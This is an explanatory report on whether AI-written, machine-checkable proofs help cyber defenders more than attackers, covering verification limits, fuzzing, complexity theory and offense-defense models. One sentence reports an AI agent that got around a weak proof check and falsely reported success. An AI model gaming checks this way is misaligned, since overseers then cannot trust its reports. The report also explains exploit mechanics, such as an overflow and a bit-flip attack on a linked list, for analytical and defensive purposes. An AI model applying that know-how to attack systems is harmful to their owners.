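# Do machine-checkable AI outputs help defenders more than attackers?

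## The claim and the terms it depends on

Formal verification means using mathematical logic to prove that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. For decades only a few research groups did it on any scale, because people had to write the proofs by hand and a proof was often many times longer than the program. AI systems can now write a good share of these proofs. A small program called a proof checker can then test each one, so no one has to trust the AI that wrote it.

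To many people in computer security, AI that produces machine-checkable proofs looks like a technology that helps only defenders. A defender wants a guarantee that a system has no way in, which a proof can supply, while an attacker only has to get in and doesn't need to prove anything. Strategies such as defensive accelerationism, Vitalik Buterin's proposal to speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, draw on this idea. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, made the same argument in May 2026, when it offered £20 million for teams to build verified security software with AI. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), if engineers can specify everything a system may do and prove that the code stays within those bounds, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find."

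The claim comes in versions of very different strength, and evidence that sinks one can leave another afloat.

The strongest version of the claim is that only defenders gain, because writing proofs has no use in an attack. One good offensive use of checkable outputs would refute this version. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, an essay from Galois, a company whose business is verification, comes close to it by calling proving a system correct "the last patch you need."

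A more careful version of the claim is that both sides gain but defenders gain more. Nora Ammann, who directs the ARIA program, argues for this version in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026). A model that finds bugs helps attackers and defenders about equally, Ammann writes, but defenders must then deploy each fix despite legacy systems and uptime requirements. Each fix also closes only one hole, while a proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes a similar, modest case: verification cannot remove every risk, but securing the parts that people can define formally still leaves an attacker fewer routes. Whether this gives defenders a net advantage depends on how much each side gains, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open which side AI as a whole benefits more.

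ARIA's claim is about the long run. It grants that attackers hold a structural advantage today, which it attributes to how people currently build software, and expects the advantage to shift to defenders once engineers have rebuilt the systems that matter. The US National Academies also see a possible structural advantage for defenders over "longer time horizons." These views are consistent with *Frontier AI’s Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), which predicts that attackers will benefit more in the short term.

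How long the long run might be depends heavily on how much work proof takes. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* uses seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, as its benchmark and infers from limited data that the effort of proof grows with the square of the size of the code. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many. If verifying seL4 could have taken as little as 8 person-years, verifying Linux would take 8 × 4,000², or 128 million person-years. By one estimate, writing Linux had taken 7,500 person-years by 2008. AI would have to reduce the effort of proof by a factor of about 17,000 to match that. The exact number is unreliable because the calculation rests on a single project and leaves out the work of writing the specification. Still, the calculation explains why advocates talk about small, critical components first.

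Critics of the claim answer that attackers have checkable outputs too, since they can test an attack by running it. Saghir (2026), in *The verification asymmetry*, argues that this easy, definite test is why AI does so well at offense. Saghir reasons that developers train models by rewarding success, and an attack either works or fails, while a defender who wrongly reports "all clear" may not find out for months. Saghir goes too far in treating the absence of bugs as uncheckable, because a formal proof can check for it within the limits of what the proof covers.

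The critics also point to those limits, since attackers can turn to whatever the proof leaves out. ARIA restricts its claim to "pure cyber," meaning attacks that work by sending bits to running code. It excludes social engineering (tricking people), misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, where a device leaks secrets through something like its power use. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. On those figures, flawless proofs for all software would leave 60 to 70 percent of the losses in place, even if no attacker changed tactics.

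### One small program and its proof

Binary search finds a value, called the key, in a sorted array. The program checks the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain the key, and repeats. Two variables, `low` and `high`, mark the ends of the part left to search.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. A specification for array search might require that, for every sorted array and every key, the program returns a position that holds the key if there is one, returns a negative number if there is none, and never reads outside the array. Testing cannot show that a program meets this specification, because no number of tests can cover every sorted array.

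The proof relies on the fact that, on every pass through the loop, if the key is in the array, it lies between `low` and `high`. This is true at the start, when the two variables mark the ends of the whole array. If the middle element is smaller than the key, everything to its left is also too small, because the array is sorted, so moving `low` to just past the middle cannot discard the key. The same reasoning applies to moving `high` when the middle element is larger. The range shrinks on every pass, so the program either finds the key or runs out of elements to search, in which case the key was never in the array. A *formal proof* is an argument like this one, written in steps so small that each follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A *proof checker*, such as the core of the Lean or Rocq systems, checks each step and accepts the proof only if all of them follow.

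Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained a binary search that Bentley had proved correct and also tested. Two decades later Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that it had a bug, and that Bloch's own version in the Java library had carried the same bug for about nine years. The fault is in the line that finds the middle:

`mid = (low + high) / 2`

An ordinary Java integer can be at most 2,147,483,647. If a binary search runs on an array of 1,500,000,001 elements and the key is in the upper half, then on the second pass `low` is 750,000,001 and `high` is 1,500,000,000. Their sum exceeds the limit and wraps round to a negative number. Halving that sum gives a negative array index, so Java stops with an error. In C, the program reads memory outside the array, with unpredictable results.

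Bentley wrote his proof on paper. A proof checker would have caught the bug only if the proof had been about 32-bit integers, for which the step "the middle lies between `low` and `high`" fails. The step is sound for mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, so the checker would have accepted a proof about them, and the program would still have crashed.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it seems to mean: the checker, the specification, and the models of the machine and its surroundings. In Bentley's case, the weak part was the model of the machine. The specification can also be weak. For example, a program that always answered "not found" would satisfy a specification that required only that the program never read outside the array.

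### Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and fuzzing

Most bugs are of no use to an attacker. In Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*, Tim Carstens and David Forscey call a failure a security failure when someone deliberately uses a defect to make the software do something such as leak data or hand over control. A defect that allows this is a *vulnerability*. If a server written in C ran the faulty search on files that strangers could upload, the overflow might well be a vulnerability. An *exploit* is the input or series of actions that uses a vulnerability. Here, it might be a very large file with the right contents.

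A *patch* is a change that removes the flaw. Bloch's patch computes the midpoint as `low + ((high - low) / 2)`, which gives the same result without the oversized sum. Patches can have bugs too. Bloch later had to correct a different fix, the one for C, after a reader pointed out that the language standard did not guarantee it would work. People also have to install the patch. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Until a business installs a patch, an attacker can study the patch to learn where that business is vulnerable.

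*Fuzzing* is the most common automatic way to find such flaws. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs, and an *oracle*, an automatic test such as a crash detector, flags the inputs that make the program misbehave. Alastair Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then turned to fuzzing because it "just works" (Donaldson 2026, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*). His group tested the compilers that prepare graphics programs for a graphics chip. They rewrote a program in ways that should not change its picture, ran both versions, and compared the results. If the pictures clearly differed, the compiler had a bug. They found bugs in every combination of chip and driver they tried. One bug let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs.

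Attackers and defenders can both use fuzzing, but it can't guarantee that a program has no bugs. A fuzzer that generated arrays of up to a million elements could run on Bentley's program for years without triggering the bug.

### Why checking matters more when an AI does the work

A proof checker's result does not depend on who wrote the proof. This was a minor convenience when a few specialists wrote the proofs, but it becomes central when an AI produces code and proofs faster than anyone can read them, and some of that output looks plausible but is wrong.

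The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann set out the argument well in *Prediction* (December 2025). He notes that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a person-day per line of code. For most software, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of such a proof, so developers live with the bugs. Language models make proofs cheaper to write. If a model hallucinates a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again, so a bad attempt wastes only computing time. AI-written code also increases the demand for proof, since the alternative is to have people review it all. The hard part then becomes specifying the properties that people care about. Kleppmann regards this as progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

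People have begun using AI to write machine-checked proofs. Donaldson, who had never used Lean, proved a sizeable theorem in it with AI help, and reports that the models improved sharply at formal proof in late 2025. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a verification system in which AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed either.

Kleppmann calls it "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past the checker, but that holds only if people run the check with some care. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of AI agents writing verified security software, records an agent that got around a weak check and reported success. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same class as malicious ones, since a Lean file can contain code that runs during the build and tampers with the result. For high-stakes cases,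 it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem in a separate, trusted file, and comparator builds the AI's proof in an isolated environment, replays it through Lean's core, and confirms that it proves the theorem in the trusted file. Users still have to trust Lean's logic, the code of its core, comparator, the isolated environment, and whoever wrote the theorem.

The core's code has had faults. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the fault did not affect checks made with comparator.

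Kleppmann predicts that proofs will become easy to produce and common, but his argument doesn't consider attackers. To conclude that defenders will gain an advantage, one must also assume that people will verify the software attackers actually target, and that attackers will not do just as well elsewhere.

### What it would mean to favor defenders

The usual measure is the *offense-defense balance*, a term from military studies. Murphy and Stone define it by the comparative investment each side needs to win. If *A* is the investment an attacker needs to succeed against a system and *D* is the investment the defender needs to prevent it, AI helps defenders more than attackers when it raises the ratio *A/D*. If AI cuts both investments to a tenth, the ratio stays the same.

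A better ratio directly helps only organizations that invest in security. Murphy and Stone think formal verification may be a real option for some well-equipped companies, unlike "trailing-edge organizations" that run old software with few security staff. An organization that invests nothing in security benefits from cheaper proofs only through the products it buys, and cheaper attacks make it worth attacking for the first time.

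Costs are hard to observe, so one can instead measure the share of attempted attacks that succeed or the total number that succeed. These two measures can move in opposite directions. If proofs halved an attacker's chance of success while AI multiplied the number of attempts by ten, defenders would suffer five times as many break-ins.

Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, group the possible measures into threat, vulnerability and consequence. In their framework, if defenders were gaining, attackers would have to give up easy methods such as stolen passwords for harder ones, flaws would become less severe and disappear sooner, and incidents would become rarer and cause smaller losses. As of mid-2025, they found encouraging signs on threat and vulnerability, but most measures of consequence were still getting worse. A claim that defenders are gaining therefore has to specify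 the measure, because improvement on one does not imply improvement on another.

Different kinds of evidence measure different things. Logic and mathematical models can show what an advantage would require. Experiments with AI provers and AI attackers measure costs under laboratory conditions. Trials in which skilled attackers try to break verified software measure how often they succeed against that software. ARIA's program includes such trials. In every eight-week cycle, an independent team spends a week trying to break what the builders have proved. Cases in which someone got past a proof show where attackers go when they can't break what was proved. Only records of real intrusions measure losses, and so little of the world's software is verified that any effect of proofs on total losses would be hard to see yet.

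## What logic says about exploits and proofs of safety

An attacker and a defender make opposite claims about the same program. Write *P* for the program, *x* for an input, and Bad(*P*, *x*) for "*P* does something forbidden when it runs on *x*." The attacker's claim is

∃*x* Bad(*P*, *x*)

or "there is an input on which *P* misbehaves." The defender's claim is

∀*x* ¬Bad(*P*, *x*)

or "for every input, *P* does not misbehave." Exactly one of the two is true. A *certificate* is the object that someone checks to settle such a claim. For the attacker's claim, one bad input is enough. For the defender's, no collection of harmless inputs is enough unless it includes every input there is, so the defender usually needs a proof.

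Take a program that copies messages into a 16-byte slot. Each message begins with a byte called `len`, which gives the length of the text, and the program puts a 4-byte header in front of the text. It accepts a message if

`len + 4 <= 16`

A byte can hold 0 to 255. If the program stores the sum in a byte too, addition wraps around at 256, so 252 + 4 gives 0 and 255 + 4 gives 3. The check therefore accepts 252 to 255 as well as the intended 0 to 12. When `len` is 252, the program writes 256 bytes into a slot made for 16, and the other 240 overwrite adjacent memory.

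The number 252 is a complete certificate that the flaw exists. Anyone can check it by running the program, without knowing how the attacker found it. To take control of the machine, an attacker would also have to choose the 240 overflowing bytes carefully, but one run could still test the resulting input.

The repaired check is `len <= 12`. If `len` is at most 12, then `len + 4` is at most 16, which is below 256, so the sum does not wrap and the message fits. This proof covers all 256 values of `len`.

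### From 256 inputs to 64 megabytes

A defender can test all 256 values instead of writing a proof, but this quickly becomes impractical as inputs grow. Some of the proofs that Anthropic's Claude has written for real libraries cover every input under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). There are about 2 to the power of 537 million such inputs, so a proof has to deal with them in groups.

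Suppose the message program reads a 64 MB file of millions of messages. The proof can use an *invariant*, a property that stays true throughout the run, like the one about `low` and `high` in binary search. Here the invariant is "the program has never written outside the slot." The repaired check keeps this true from one message to the next, so the proof is the same length for two messages as for ten million.

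Someone has to find the invariant, which can be very hard in real programs. The file formats in which verification tools exchange results treat the two claims differently. Under *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, a tool that finds a violation supplies, whenever possible, a concrete run of the program that leads to it. A tool that finds a program correct has to supply invariants, contracts for the program's parts, and ranking functions, which show that loops end. Researchers have not settled how best to write and check certificates of correctness. For this reason, *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026), which describes a way to verify C programs by turning them into circuits, covers only certificates of violation.

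### Does every safe program have a short proof?

For bounded inputs, this is close to the open problem of whether NP equals coNP. Suppose inputs have at most *n* bits and the program always stops within a number of steps polynomial in *n*, such as *n*². Then "is there a bad input?" belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is every input safe?" belongs to coNP, where every "no" has such a certificate.

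Nobody knows whether NP and coNP are the same, but most researchers believe they differ. If they do, any proof system has safe programs whose shortest proofs of safety grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the program. Exploits never have this problem, since an exploit is no longer than the longest input the program accepts.

Membership in NP means that a bad input is easy to check, but it may still be very hard to find. For example, a program might misbehave only on inputs that contain one particular 128-bit number. Deciding whether a program has a bad input is also exactly as hard as deciding whether it has none, because any method that always answers one question correctly also answers the other. Membership in NP therefore does not imply that attackers have the easier search.

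The theory also describes the worst case, and most code is much easier to analyze. Programmers usually have some reason to think their code works, and a proof can often follow that reason. If the code is too complicated for a proof, the defender can rewrite it. For example, `len <= 12` checks what `len + 4 <= 16` was meant to check, and it is easier to reason about because it contains no addition.

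### Rice's theorem

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs are safe and others are not, so the theorem covers safety, and people sometimes cite it as a reason to think that verification is hopeless. The theorem concerns idealized programs with no limit on time or memory.

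Even in this setting, a search through inputs can confirm that a program has a flaw but not that it is safe. The search runs the program on all possible inputs in rotation, giving each a few steps at a time and adding new inputs along the way. It will eventually find an input that makes the program misbehave if one exists, but otherwise it runs forever without an answer.

Searching for an exploit and a proof of safety at the same time still cannot determine whether a program is safe in every case. If every safe program had a proof of its safety, one of the two searches would always stop, giving a way to decide the safety of any program. Rice showed that this is impossible, so some safe programs have no proof, however good the proof system is.

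This matters less to engineers than it might seem, because they only need a proof for the program they plan to use, and they can choose that program with the proof in mind. They can also use a tool that sometimes answers "don't know" and treat that answer as a rejection. An attacker has to take the program as it is. Since real computers have finite memory, the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but they have far too many possible states for anyone to check one by one.

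In practice, an AI can still miss a proof of safety or an exploit that exists. A defender whose AI finds no proof therefore can't conclude that the program has a flaw, and an attacker whose AI finds no exploit can't conclude that the program is safe.

### Running on the real machine

An attacker tests an exploit on a real computer, so the test covers the effects of the compiler, the processor and the operating system. The attacker can be wrong about how any of them works and still succeed. A proof holds only for a mathematical model of them, and that model can be wrong, as it was for Bentley's binary search.

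The same could happen with the length check. In C, adding 4 to a byte normally produces a wider integer, which does not wrap at 256. The flaw appears only if the programmer stores the sum in a byte before comparing it with 16. Someone who overlooked that step could write a model in which the faulty check is safe, but sending 252 to the real program would still expose the flaw.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) recommends that a program with fixed rules, rather than a language model, translate the code into the model. An error in a rule can then be corrected once for all the code it affects. The paper also suggests a lighter check, differential fuzzing, in which defenders test the model by running it and the original code on the same inputs and comparing the results. For the length check, 256 runs would find every disagreement. For 64 MB inputs, the method can test only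 a sample, so confidence in the model rests partly on testing.

Another approach is to prove properties of the compiled program, the instructions that the processor runs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes such a proof for a complete Linux program on the x86 processors common in PCs and servers. Its trusted base is much smaller because the proof doesn't rely on a model of the programming language or a correct compiler. In the length check, the compiled instructions determine whether the sum wraps. The proof still depends on models of the processor and of Linux.

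Exploits have a weaker version of the same limitation, since a successful run shows only that the attack works on the setup where it ran. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out that Anthropic tested AI-written Firefox exploits without the browser's sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the computer. Those exploits might not work on a normal copy of Firefox. An attacker can find out by trying the exploit on the real target, but risks being noticed.

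An attack certificate also needs some definition of "bad." A crash counts as bad without anyone having to write a definition. Logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). If the message program delivered Alice's messages to Bob, nothing would crash. To find such bugs automatically, a defender would first have to write down who may read what. If Bob were the attacker, he would only have to check whether he had Alice's messages.

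### Can people review a proof?

A proof checker removes the need to read a proof, but someone still has to read the definitions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore argues that bug reports deserve more confidence than claims of verification. A person can read and understand a bug report, whereas a claim of verification depends on a trusted base that is hard to review. Since the claim covers every input, a mistake anywhere in that base may invalidate it.

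Keles thinks AI has made this worse. When verification took experts years, their reputations depended on proving something worthwhile, and other researchers examined the results. Keles estimates that AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by 1,000, and that kind of scrutiny cannot keep up. Keles wants people to state which properties have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

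The logical form of the two claims supports Keles. A reviewer judging a bug report has to decide whether one behavior is wrong, while a reviewer judging a specification has to decide whether it classifies every behavior correctly, including ones nobody has thought of. A careless specification can make a proof vacuous, meaning that the proof is valid but shows nothing useful about the program.

How hard the review is in practice depends on what it is compared with. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. People have to trust the specifications and processor model that the proofs rest on, which come to about 26,000 lines, or one for every 250 lines of proof. Those 26,000 lines are still three times the length of seL4's C code. But the part that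 describes the processor could be reused for other programs on the same kind of chip, so it would not need a new review for each program.

In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human work went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. A full cryptographic protocol can require someone to audit a thousand lines of Lean, but Succinct found this significantly easier than checking by hand that every argument in the original paper was sound. Keles is right that definitions are harder to review than a bug report, though they can still be much easier to review than what people would otherwise have to read.

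Keles also overrates bug reports. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped offering rewards for bug reports after a flood of AI-generated spam, according to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, a post from the security company AISLE. A report that only describes a flaw in prose isn't a certificate, so the maintainer has to find out whether the flaw exists. Maintainers could require an input that triggers the flaw and have a machine run it, though this would help little with logic bugs. Volume is a problem even for good reports. Most of the bugs that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human, according to Help Net Security.

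All of this reviewing falls on defenders, because attackers have nobody to persuade.

### Exploits as programs for an accidental computer

So far, this report has treated an exploit as an input that makes a program misbehave. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), Dullien defines exploits more exactly and uses that definition to prove that one small program cannot be exploited, even by an attacker who can tamper with its memory.

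Dullien starts from the machine the programmer intended, a set of states with rules for moving between them as inputs arrive. The program simulates this intended machine on a real computer, which has vastly more states than the simulation needs. Some of the computer's states represent states of the intended machine, and some are brief steps between them. Dullien calls the rest *weird states*. They have no meaning in the intended machine, but a bug or a hardware fault can put the computer into one.

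When this happens, the program keeps applying its usual operations to data they weren't designed for, and the attacker's inputs determine which operations run. Those inputs are in effect a program for an accidental computer, the *weird machine*. Dullien defines an exploit as a program for the weird machine that violates a security property of the intended machine. In the message example, a `len` of 252 puts the computer into a weird state, and the attacker's next inputs are the program.

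*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) defines an exploit differently, as an attack with an effect that no code in the original programming language could have produced. This definition covers memory corruption well but leaves out data theft through a mistake in the program's ordinary logic. Dullien's definition includes anything that violates the stated security property once the machine is in a weird state.

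Dullien's account also explains why experts often wrongly dismiss a bug as harmless. "Nobody can exploit this bug" is a claim about every possible program for a computer that no one designed or documented. Dullien cites flaws in the Sendmail mail server and the Apache web server, and random bit flips in memory chips. In each case, much of the security community was convinced that attackers could not exploit the fault, but attackers or researchers then did.

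Such a claim can still be proved if the program is simple enough. Dullien's example is a server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of 32-bit numbers, each pair consisting of a password and a secret. When someone sends a stored password, the server returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. The security property is that *n* attempts give an attacker at most an *n*/2³² chance of getting someone else's secret, the same as guessing. Dullien then assumes an unrealistically strong attacker, who can pause the server at any moment and flip any one bit of its memory outside seven protected cells.

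One version of the server keeps its pairs in a linked list. Each record has three cells, which hold a password, a secret and the address of the next record. The attack on this version goes as follows.

1. The attacker stores and removes pairs until one of the attacker's own records sits just before the defender's.
2. The attacker flips a bit in an address so that it points one cell too far. The server now misreads the attacker's record. It takes the attacker's secret for a password, and the defender's password for an address.
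3. The attacker sends that secret as a password. The server finds a match and deletes the supposed record. In doing so, it overwrites the defender's password with an address, which in Dullien's example is 12.
4. The attacker sends 12 as the password and receives the defender's secret.

Throughout the attack, the server runs its own instructions in an order its code allows, so a defense that only stops attackers from diverting a program to other instructions would not have helped.

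The other version keeps the pairs in a plain array, with no addresses to corrupt. Dullien considers what a single bit flip can do there, such as altering a password or a secret, or giving two pairs the same password. In every case, an attacker who could not flip bits would learn at least as much by sending at most 10,000 extra messages, mainly to fill empty places in the array and clear them again. An attacker who makes *n* attempts and flips a bit therefore does no better than one who makes *n* + 10,000 attempts without the flip. If *n* is small, the chance of success is at most about 1 in 430,000. This version is slower, since the server may have to search the whole array for each password.

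The proof assumes that the server is secure when nobody corrupts its memory, and it covers only the contest that Dullien defined, in which the defender stores a secret and never collects it. In Dullien's code, when someone collects a secret, the server erases the password but leaves the secret in memory. An attacker who then flipped a bit in the empty password cell would give the leftover secret a password that the attacker knows, and could use it to collect the secret again. The proof is still valid for the contest, but users of a real server would collect their secrets.

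Within its model, a proof can end the search for flaws, which no exploit can do. Suppose someone reports that 252 gets past the original length check, and a maintainer blocks only that value. The values 253, 254 and 255 still work, and the report doesn't show how many flaws remain, so attackers and defenders both have reason to keep looking. Once there is a proof for `len <= 12`, neither side has any value of `len` left to look for. An exploit is easier to check than a proof, because it is one input that can be tested in a single run. The proof ends the search only as far as the real machine behaves like the model.

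## Models of the contest between attacker and defender

How much a defender gains from a proof depends on the flaws it doesn't cover and on what attackers target instead. Several researchers have built simple mathematical models of this contest between attackers and defenders. Nobody has measured the models' quantities well enough to predict a winner, but the models show which assumptions a defensive advantage depends on.

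Some older definitions of the offense-defense balance treated it as a fixed ratio between the two sides' spending, so that if $3 million of attack beats $1 million of defense, $6 million beats $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, drop this assumption. They use a function *F*(*A*, *D*) for the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*, and ask what happens when both investments grow together. Their question matters for AI because a better tool for finding flaws acts like a larger investment by everyone who uses it.

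### When both sides search harder

Their model of cyberattacks concerns the *zero day*, a vulnerability that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes *D* of them, also at random. The defender has missed a share (*N* − *D*)/*N* of all the flaws, so the attacker can expect to hold

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

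zero days. If the program has 100 flaws and both sides find equally many, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

If the attacker and defender each find 10 of 100 flaws, they will rarely find the same ones, and nine of the attacker's ten will still work. More searching by both sides gives the attacker more working flaws until each side has found 50. After that, the overlap grows faster than the number of flaws the attacker finds, so the number that work falls, reaching zero once the defender has found all 100. To expect one working zero day, an attacker has to find 2 flaws when the defender has fixed 50, 10 when the defender has fixed 90, and all 100 when the defender has fixed 99.

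Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they also find it in ground invasions. A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, since an invader can march through the gap. Before the Second World War, France left the Belgian border outside its Maginot Line, and Germany's successful invasion plan depended on that gap.

The pattern appears only if the defender can eventually cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship can do this against missiles, because each interceptor has some chance of missing and large numbers of interceptors would interfere with one another. If both sides double their missiles, twice as many attacking missiles hit the ship. Phishing may be more like missile defense than like bug search, because no amount of training guarantees that no employee will ever fall for a message. Garfinkel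 and Dafoe leave social engineering to future work.

A proof gives the defender this full coverage for one class of flaws, but a defender who relies on searching never learns what *N* is.

The model assumes that no new flaws arrive during the contest. Murphy and Stone point out that new features, suppliers' updates and even bug fixes add flaws to real systems. Defenders reach the favorable end of the table only if they remove flaws faster than developers add them. An organization that invests nothing in security stays at *D* = 0, where the attacker can exploit every flaw they find.

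### A worked example with 100 flaws

One working flaw may be all an attacker needs, so the chance that there is at least one matters more than the expected number. Suppose again that a system has 100 flaws. The attacker finds each with probability 0.05, and the defender has already fixed each with probability 0.9. A given flaw is usable if the attacker found it and the defender did not fix it, which has probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. If all these events are independent, the chance of at least one usable flaw is

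1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 = 39 percent.

The defender could do better by searching harder. Raising the probability of fixing each flaw from 0.9 to 0.99 makes each one a tenth as likely to be usable, and the chance falls to 5 percent.

The defender could instead prove that 80 of the 100 flaws are absent and leave the other 20 unchanged. The chance is then 1 − (1 − 0.005)^20, or 9.5 percent.

In this example, better searching reduces risk more than a proof that covers most of the system. But going from 90 to 99 percent means finding nine in ten of the flaws that earlier searches missed, and the defender cannot confirm having done so, whereas a proof checker can confirm the proof. The two methods also work well together. If 80 flaws are proved absent and each of the rest has a 0.99 chance of being fixed, the risk is 1 percent.

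These figures depend above all on the assumption that the attacker and defender find flaws independently. Suppose the defender still fixes 90 of the 100 flaws and the attacker still finds 5 on average, but both use the same AI model and the defender uses it first. The defender has then already fixed everything the attacker finds, so the risk is zero. Now suppose instead that the attacker's model has a 50 percent chance of finding each of the 10 remaining flaws and no chance of finding any of the other 90. The averages are the same, but the risk is 99.9 percent.

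Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) makes the same point with larger numbers. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), he compares a strong defensive AI that finds and blocks a million flaws and methods of attack with a weak offensive AI that finds a thousand. If both draw at random from a large pool, the attacker needs only one that the defender missed. If the defender finds everything the attacker can find, the attacker has nothing left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that the flaws found by highly optimized tools may overlap more than those found by people, which would favor defenders.

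Fixes are not independent either, because a company that has skipped one update has often skipped others. Suppose 90 percent of companies have installed every fix and 10 percent have installed none. The average flaw still has a 0.9 probability of being fixed. The average risk falls to about 10 percent, but nearly all of it is concentrated in the companies that installed nothing, each of which has a 99 percent chance of being open to attack.

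The figure of 9.5 percent also assumes that the attacker doesn't react to the proof. An attacker who knows that 80 flaws are gone can put all the effort into the other 20. If five times the effort per flaw means five times the chance of finding it, that chance rises from 0.05 to 0.25, and the risk rises to 40 percent, slightly higher than before the proof. The defender can also redirect the effort that the proof frees. Fixing 98 percent of the remaining flaws instead of 90 would return the risk to 9.5 percent. A proof of part of a system can therefore reduce the risk greatly or not at all, depending on whether the defender uses the freed effort.

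### Outspending attackers or ending the search

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a corporate network. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that AI models process), at a cost of about $12,500. The institute saw no sign of diminishing returns up to that budget. The technology writer Drew Breunig concluded in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) that to harden a system, a defender must "spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend exploiting them." Breunig compares this to Bitcoin-style *proof of work*, in which success depends on how much computing someone pays for. On this view, the market value of an exploit sets the cost of security because it determines how much attackers are willing to spend.

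Breunig sees an advantage here for widely used open-source software. Many companies depend on it and can pay to search it for vulnerabilities, so together they may spend more on it than any one of them could spend on its own code. But Breunig also notes that an exploit for such software is worth more, so attackers will spend more too.

The evidence for a pure spending race is weak. The institute's test measured how far a model got through a 32-step attack on a network, and a model may keep making progress there long after a search of one fixed program would have stopped finding anything new. The programmer antirez rejects the proof-of-work analogy for a related reason. Enough computing is guaranteed to solve a proof-of-work puzzle, but repeated searches of the same code eventually repeat themselves, and after that the model's ability sets the limit. His example is a bug in the OpenBSD operating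 system caused by a combination of several small faults. He argues that a weak model may report one of the faults by guesswork but will never understand how they combine, however many times it runs. He expects better models and earlier access to them to decide the outcome, rather than more computing.

If antirez is right, a defender can't find every vulnerability by searching. A defender who has found everything one model can find has to search again when a better model comes out, and is exposed if attackers get it first.

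The cost of a proof depends on the size and complexity of the code and on how hard the property is to state, but not on the attacker's budget. Suppose an exploit for some program sells for $1 million. By Breunig's rule, defenders might have to spend about that much on searching, so a $300,000 proof that no such exploit exists would save them money. If the exploit sells for $20,000, searching is cheaper. Proof therefore makes most sense for software that attackers value highly. The many users of an open-source library can share the cost of a proof, as they can the cost of searching.

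The proof also stays valid when a better model appears, provided nobody changes the code. A change can require a new proof, so the defender may have to spend again. For every property that nobody has proved, the race continues at whatever level of spending attackers will accept.

### The cheapest route

So far the contest has been about flaws in one system, but an attacker who wants a company's data can often choose between very different ways to get it. *Displacement* is the move from a protected part of a system to an unprotected one. In the simplest model, a rational attacker takes the cheapest route. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) shows that when only one target is valuable, the defender's best response is to make the cheapest route to it as expensive as possible. In one example, a simplified data center, the best plan splits the budget equally between the first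 step of the attacker's path and the last step, into the database. Spending the whole budget on the database would let the attacker take the front-end server at no cost.

Suppose three routes into a company cost an attacker $10,000, $40,000 and $60,000. The attacker will choose the $10,000 route. If a proof closes that route completely, the cost of an attack rises only to $40,000. Closing the $40,000 route first would have left the cost at $10,000.

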